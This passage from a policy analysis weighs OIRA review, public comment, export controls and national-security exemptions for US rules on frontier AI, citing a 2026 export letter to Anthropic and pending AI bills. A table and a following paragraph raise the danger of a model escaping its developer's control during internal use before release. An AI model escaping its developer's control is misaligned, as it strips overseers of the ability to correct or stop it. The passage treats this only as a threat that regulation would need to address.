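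OIRA is also limited by its small staff, which had 58 full-time employees in the 2025 fiscal year. If it still reviewed 500 to 700 rules a year, that would average roughly nine to twelve per employee, and employees might also have other duties. An AI agency should not expect OIRA to find technical errors in a test for dangerous capabilities. Experts in other departments and outside researchers are more likely to find them.

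### Comparing alternatives

If an agency doesn't have to follow Circular A-4, it may adopt its first idea without checking for cheaper or safer alternatives. It might require every developer to run the same test when publishing each company's results would achieve nearly as much, or it might exempt the small models that pose the greatest biological risks.

The circular does not guarantee a good comparison, though. Ellig, reporting on a Mercatus Center project that scored agencies' analyses, found that agencies often impose hundreds of millions of dollars in costs without knowing whether a rule will solve a significant problem or whether a better alternative exists. Robinson reached a similar view. Skipping the circular therefore gives up less than its text suggests, but it also removes one of the few reasons an agency has to look for alternatives.

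Export rules can leave very large costs uncounted. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists. They matched the lists with records of which companies sell to which, then tracked the suppliers' share prices from 10 days before each announcement to 20 days after, covering 250 events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. The shares fell about 2.5% relative to the predictions of standard stock market models. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion.

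Crosignani and colleagues also compared affected suppliers with similar American companies that exported to China, from three years before a listing to three years after. The affected suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment fell, and they did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. They also became more cautious than the law required, ending 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed than they otherwise would have. The listed companies found other suppliers in China and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries.

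A fall in market value is not the same as a cost to society, since foreign competitors may gain some of the lost business. If the $130 billion represents lost future profits discounted at 7%, it equals roughly $9 billion a year across all the listings. Crosignani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and did not measure the security benefits, which could exceed the losses. In a later paper, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli traced the losses to American mutual funds and found that funds with more exposure to the affected suppliers were more volatile and performed worse.

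An official weighing the controls would still want to know about a loss of this size, which BIS's estimates of paperwork hours do not show. AI companies can be similarly cautious, as Anthropic's shutdown for all users in June 2026 showed. A comparison of alternatives would have to count the people a company cuts off to be safe as well as those the government means to restrict.

### Errors that outsiders could correct

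Outsiders often know things about a rule that the agency does not. The trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent says that comments on trade rules have often led agencies to correct errors, clarify ambiguities and adjust the standards. The firm has an interest in the practice because clients pay it partly to write such comments, but the connected-vehicles rule supports its view.

An agency could make many mistakes in writing an AI rule. Suppose it required a biological-weapons test for every "new model" without defining the term. A developer that adjusted its chatbot every week might have to run the test 52 times a year, while another that added a powerful search tool to an old model might never have to run it. Developers would quickly notice the first problem, and independent safety researchers would probably notice the second.

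Comments after a rule takes effect can still help. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that GAO found BIS used public comments and industry research to clarify its chip rules. But if an interim final rule contains a mistake, companies have to comply with it until BIS corrects it. Some company representatives told GAO that Commerce should go back to proposing rules first.

The foreign affairs exemption also makes errors harder to catch. Knowles (2014), in *National Security Rulemaking*, objects that an agency can skip public comment without explaining in advance why it would be harmful, then claim the exemption only after someone sues. He would require the agency to claim the exemption when it decides to skip comment. He also argues that the exemption and agencies' overuse of classification together shield most security rules from public scrutiny. His argument is legal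 and historical, so it can't be used to estimate how many mistakes public comment would have prevented.

### Favouritism

When the government restricts one company without publishing a standard, outsiders cannot easily tell a security decision from a political one. Rozenshtein called the June 2026 order a "standardless export letter" that grew out of disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. He noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. This does not prove that officials acted out of hostility, but a published test for every developer would have made that suspicion much easier to check.

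Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that officials should be able to block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in light of an outside assessment, according to Rozenshtein. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". So Anthropic objected to the process the government used, not to the existence of such a power, though the company had a strong interest in the outcome.

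The Cato Institute thought the letter failed or raised serious doubts on each of four rule-of-law principles: people should be able to find out what the rules are, know them before they act, deal only with officials who have clear authority, and be treated the same as others in their position. The R Street Institute, a research group that favours limited government, added that any later administration could use the same tool against a company it found inconvenient. That worry is more credible because Michael, according to Stan, said yes when asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line.

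These criticisms are stronger against secret letters than against skipping OIRA. An agency could satisfy most of Cato's principles without a cost-benefit analysis by publishing a clear rule for all developers, giving them six months' notice and applying it equally. Review helps with subtler favouritism, where a general rule's threshold happens to spare one company. Such a favour would be harder to hide if the agency had to explain why it chose 10^26 operations over 10^25 and respond to the companies the rule still covers.

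Even decisions about single companies could be more open. Moloney (2025) proposes that the interagency committee for the Entity List, BIS's main restricted list, give each listed party a fact-based security justification and cite the part of ECRA it relies on. If Commerce had done this in June, Anthropic would have known which facts to dispute.

### How easily the next administration could undo it

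A security order can be withdrawn as quickly as it was issued. The Trump administration used a press release to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO later concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. An AI company that had spent heavily on compliance would have had little warning and ended up worse off than one that had waited. If developers expect such reversals, they have less reason to invest in safety measures that only a security order requires.

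To repeal a rule, an agency normally needs another round of comments and a reasoned explanation. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not explained the repeal adequately. A record of costs, benefits and alternatives makes it easier to show that an explanation is weak. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) removes this protection against poorly explained repeals for export rules.

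Full review offers much less protection against a resolution of Congress under the Congressional Review Act. Graham and Noe count only one resolution that overturned a rule before 2017, but 16 in President Trump's first term, three under President Biden and 22 more by early February 2026. They point out that Congress is not formally required to consider the cost-benefit analysis, so it can overturn a rule even if the benefits exceed the costs. An AI rule finished in the last months of a president's term would be vulnerable however carefully the agency had analysed it.

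This weakens the argument for thorough review and supports finishing a rule well before an election, or getting Congress to write the duty into law. It doesn't support a security order, because the Congressional Review Act covers security rules too. Rozenshtein prefers legislation, with meaningful standards and a defined process for any licensing of frontier models.

### Foreign-threat law and domestic dangers

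The security statutes mostly deal with foreign adversaries. Donohue describes the agencies involved as defending the country's political system from "(primarily foreign) attack". An AI catastrophe could instead begin with an American company's system, running on its own computers, with no foreigner involved.

The mismatch is clearest for export controls. R Street Institute staff point out that officials enforce these controls by checking serial numbers, inspecting storage sites and visiting buyers, none of which works for a model that customers use through the internet. They add that the June letter did not stop an American from asking Fable 5 a question and passing the answer to a foreigner. The letter protected the public from any American who might have used the model to attack a power grid only because Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality and had to switch the model off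 for everyone.

One good reply is that not all security law depends on foreign involvement. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act when it proposed to ask American developers about self-replicating models, though the act gives officials little power to make a developer fix the problems they find. Another good reply is that security agencies have expertise that a civilian regulator may lack, especially in hacking and weapons. That is a reason for them to help write and run the tests, which they can do under an ordinary rule.

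The fit therefore depends on the danger.

| Danger | Fit with foreign-threat law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government steals a model's weights | Good | The threat is foreign, and secrecy may help to catch the thief |
| A foreign military uses an American model online | Partial | The purpose fits, but remote use may not count as an export |
| Someone uses a model to make a biological weapon | Partial | Foreign-access controls miss an attacker in the United States |
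| A model causes a disastrous accident in a hospital network or power grid | Poor | There may be no attacker |
| A model escapes its developer's control | Poor | The danger can begin inside the company before any release or export |

Even the hypothetical testing rule might come too late to prevent a model from escaping. A company might use a new model internally for months before selling it, and the model could escape before a duty to test ahead of public release applied. A useful rule would have to cover training and internal use, which have even less to do with foreign affairs than a sale to an American customer does.

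Treating these cases as national security could also weaken limits elsewhere. *Delegating National Security* (Knowles, 2021) argues that a national security exception to proposed limits on how much power Congress may hand to agencies would defeat the limits' purpose, partly because officials would have a reason to redescribe ordinary regulation as security work. The APA exempts rules on military and foreign affairs functions, but Donohue notes that the Defense Department's procedures for guidance documents also exempt anything on national security or homeland security. If a chatbot's reliability counts as national security, an agency could say the same about the safety of medicines, dams or banking software.

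The national security label could also distort the content of the AI rule. An agency that had to cite a foreign threat to avoid review would have a reason to focus its rule on foreign users and stolen weights, where its legal argument would be strongest. It would have less reason to cover a badly tested model running on a U.S. server, even if its own experts thought that was the greater danger.

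## Could review be made faster without being dropped?

OIRA could review an AI rule in about a month without any change in the law, because Executive Order 12866 sets a maximum time for review and no minimum. In an emergency, an agency could restrict a dangerous model within days, then take comments and analyse costs and benefits. Agencies do not always finish that work, though, so a fast procedure needs some way to make them finish it.

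### Reviews in 28 days

On 21 October 2025, OIRA issued a memorandum on speeding up its review of deregulatory rules. *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (National Law Review, 2025) describes presumptive deadlines of 28 days for deregulatory rules that need a factual record and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face. OIRA could set the same deadlines for AI rules with another memorandum.

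If OIRA reviewed the proposed and final versions of a testing rule in 28 days each, instead of the usual 90 and 45, review would take 79 fewer days. That is about 5% of the four years that GAO found rules take on average. The saving matters more to an agency that moves fast, such as BIS, which took 112 days to get from its formal proposal on connected vehicles to the final rule.

The memorandum is only modest evidence that OIRA could review an AI rule this quickly. OIRA may miss the memorandum's targets, and a White House that wants a repeal has little reason to look for faults in it. The National Law Review article also warns that shorter reviews leave OMB less time to revise drafts and outsiders less time to seek changes. Four weeks might be enough for the departments of Defense, Energy and Health to comment on a biological-weapons test, but only if they had seen earlier drafts. OIRA's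 small staff would also have to put other rules aside.

### Acting first in an emergency

Section 6(a)(3)(D) of Executive Order 12866 applies in emergencies and when a law requires an agency to act faster than normal review allows. It lets the agency notify OIRA and postpone the steps it has no time for, but sets no deadline for any analysis the agency postpones.

It also has no effect on public comment. The agency can skip comment only if it has good cause and explains its reasons in the published rule. Courts accept good cause when delay would be dangerous. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit let aviation officials skip comment on rules for revoking the licences of foreign pilots they considered security threats. But in 2018 the Second Circuit rejected the federal highway safety agency's claim of good cause, holding that an agency cannot create good cause through its own delay. An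 agency would have a strong claim if it had just learned that a public model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but a weak one if it had spent two years designing a test.

An agency can analyse a rule's effects even in an emergency. In autumn 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or regularly tested. OIRA reviewed the rule in about three weeks, and OSHA published it with estimates of its costs and the deaths it would prevent. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022 because it thought OSHA had authority over workplace dangers but not over public health in general. An AI agency that relied on an old statute could lose for a similar reason, even if it had analysed its rule quickly and carefully.

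The weakness of interim final rules is that the agency already has the rule it wants before anyone comments. GAO reported in 2012 that agencies asked for comments on 77 major rules they had issued without first proposing them, but did not follow up on about a third. When agencies did respond to comments, they often improved the rules.

The ten-for-one order makes this problem worse. An interim AI rule issued for good cause could meet Clark's condition for the national-security exemption, but a permanent replacement issued after public comment probably could not. The agency might then have to find ten rules to repeal, so it would have a reason to leave the interim rule in place.

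An expiry date on interim rules would help. If a rule lapsed after six months, the agency would have to finish the analysis and answer the comments by then or lose the rule. But some developers might wait for the rule to lapse, and a danger can last longer than six months, so the agency might need one extension with published reasons.

The table shows the shortest wait under each procedure, assuming 60 days for any comment period held before the final rule. It leaves out the time to draft the rule and answer comments, and the delay that normally follows publication.

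| Procedure | Shortest wait | Done before the rule applies | Left until afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 195 days | OIRA review, full analysis and public comment | Nothing |
| Two 28-day reviews | 116 days | OIRA review, full analysis and public comment | Nothing |
| Interim final rule with a 28-day review | 28 days | OIRA review and a short analysis | Full analysis and public comment |
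| Emergency clause and good cause | A few days | Notice to OIRA | Any remaining review, analysis and public comment |

### A public analysis with a classified annex

Secret evidence does not have to slow any of these procedures much. An agency could publish its cost estimates, the alternatives it considered and a break-even table, and put intelligence reports and dangerous test results in a classified annex. Reviewers with clearance could read the annex while they reviewed the rest. The agency would need extra time to check the public part for secrets.

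In the earlier example of a $500 million testing rule, the break-even calculation would be public, and the annex could contain the intelligence behind the estimate that a catastrophe has a 1-in-100 chance each year. A judge could read the annex privately, but the developer's lawyers might never see it.

An annex is much less useful if it contains everything that matters, as TSA's secret study of body scanners seems to have done. The Department of Justice avoided this problem in its bulk-data rule.

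### Two security bills

The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether using a model on an American server counts as an export, which is one of the main legal doubts about the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows that it was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August.

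The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of software or technology over a network if the secretary of commerce first determined that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill keeps ECRA's exemption from the APA, so BIS could issue such a rule without first taking comments, and a company could not sue on the ground that it was arbitrary. The bill does not mention OIRA, so the president's order would apply as it does to other export rules.

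The bill also requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed of any planned regulation, in a classified setting if necessary. Commerce would have to tell them what the risk is, how the regulation addresses it and how the regulation may affect the economy. A regulatory impact analysis contains similar information, but it also compares alternatives, and the public can usually read it. The committees could not block the regulation. The requirement covers only regulations, so Commerce might not think it had to tell the committees before sending a letter to one company.

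The American AI Security Act would cover domestic releases, which export law mostly cannot. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 18 September 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, developers would have to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release. The NSA would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would widen the kind of review that Executive Order 14409 left voluntary and make it compulsory.

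If Congress gives this job to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, it should specify in the law whether the rules need public comment and OIRA review. Otherwise, officials could argue that rules on NSA testing involve a military function and need neither. A court might reject the argument about comment, since the rules would govern products sold to civilians, but the litigation could take years. Congress could avoid that litigation by copying the Defense Production Act's short comment period and its allowance for temporary rules. It would also have to specify whether a developer can appeal to a court if the NSA finds a model too dangerous.

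### Leaving the tests to auditors

Congress could also reduce the number of rules an agency has to write. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill grew out of their broader discussion draft from June. That draft would authorize CAISI to run a system in which independent companies regularly evaluate how well developers reduce risk, according to LawAI, a research institute.

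Under such a system, a federal rule could set who needs an audit, how often, and who may conduct audits. The auditors could then change their tests as models changed, without a new rule or another OIRA review. But the public would lose its chance to comment on the tests, and developers who choose and pay their own auditors might look for lenient ones. The agency could reduce that risk by assigning auditors itself.

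None of these bills had become law by early December. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will control the new Congress, with 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate according to a mid-November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks AI legislation will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. An AI bill will therefore need either President Trump's support or many Republican votes.

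### Amodei's outline for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a limit on using AI to improve AI, and powers to slow the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Under these, developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

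The outline covers training and internal use, so unlike the imagined testing rule, it would apply to a model that escaped before release. Amodei says decisions to block a model should follow "a well-defined administrative process" to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". OIRA would not review a decision about one model, so the law would have to provide the protections that Anthropic lacked in June, such as a published standard, a deadline for the decision and an appeal.

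The First Amendment may also require those protections. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats limits on releasing open models as an administrative prior restraint, a system in which officials must give permission before someone may publish. Courts usually require such a system to have clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge.

Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A numerical limit is easier to write into a rule and check than such judgements. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially, before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates, with high uncertainty, that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.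 Lengthening the wait for every developer would be a general rule, and probably a significant one. OIRA could usefully ask what each extra month would cost and how much safety work developers could do in that time.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan involves "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses making many small custom models cannot. The article adds that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones people can download and alter.

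Whether the charge is fair depends largely on the threshold. In October, Sacks criticized a bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $20 million. That threshold would spare most small companies today but cover some well-funded startups. BIS's 2024 threshold of 10^26 corresponds to about $200 million. Sacks's point is stronger for the future, because a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

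A threshold based on money would become outdated in a different way. In July, Representative Ted Lieu's office relayed a Politico report on a proposed House bill that would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI. The bill would generally cover models developed with at least $100 million of computing resources (Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action bipartisan House bill*). Such a law would put little burden on startups, but it would miss a cheap model trained on dangerous biological data.

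The worry about capture is a good reason to keep OIRA review and public comment. Reviewers could ask whether a rule would harm competition, and whether a higher threshold or lighter duties for small developers would work just as well. Startups could also object in public instead of depending on contacts in the White House. Acting without a formal process does not prevent capture. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, argued after the June episode that without a structured institution, unvalidated claims by private companies determine public outcomes.

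### Would a new law have to exempt its rules from OIRA?

A new AI law would not exempt its rules from OIRA review unless Congress said so, because Executive Order 12866 applies to significant rules under any statute. Congress can limit the review, as it has for decades through spending laws that stop OMB from reviewing agricultural marketing orders, which regulate the sale of crops such as oranges and almonds.

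The best argument for an exemption is that if Congress passed an AI law over a president's veto, that president's OIRA could hold up the rules that carry it out. An exemption would not solve this, because the president could still tell the agency head to delay the rules.

A deadline in the statute would work better. In 1986 a federal judge in Washington ruled that OMB could not use its review to delay hazardous-waste rules past a deadline Congress had set. A short deadline would also bring an AI rule under the emergency clause, and OIRA could still comment in the time available.

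Congress could, for example, give the agency 90 days to issue an interim rule and a year to replace it with a final one, after public comment and a full analysis. If the agency missed either date, someone harmed by the delay could ask a court under the APA to order it to issue the rule. No one can ask a court to do this when an agency breaks a promise to OIRA.
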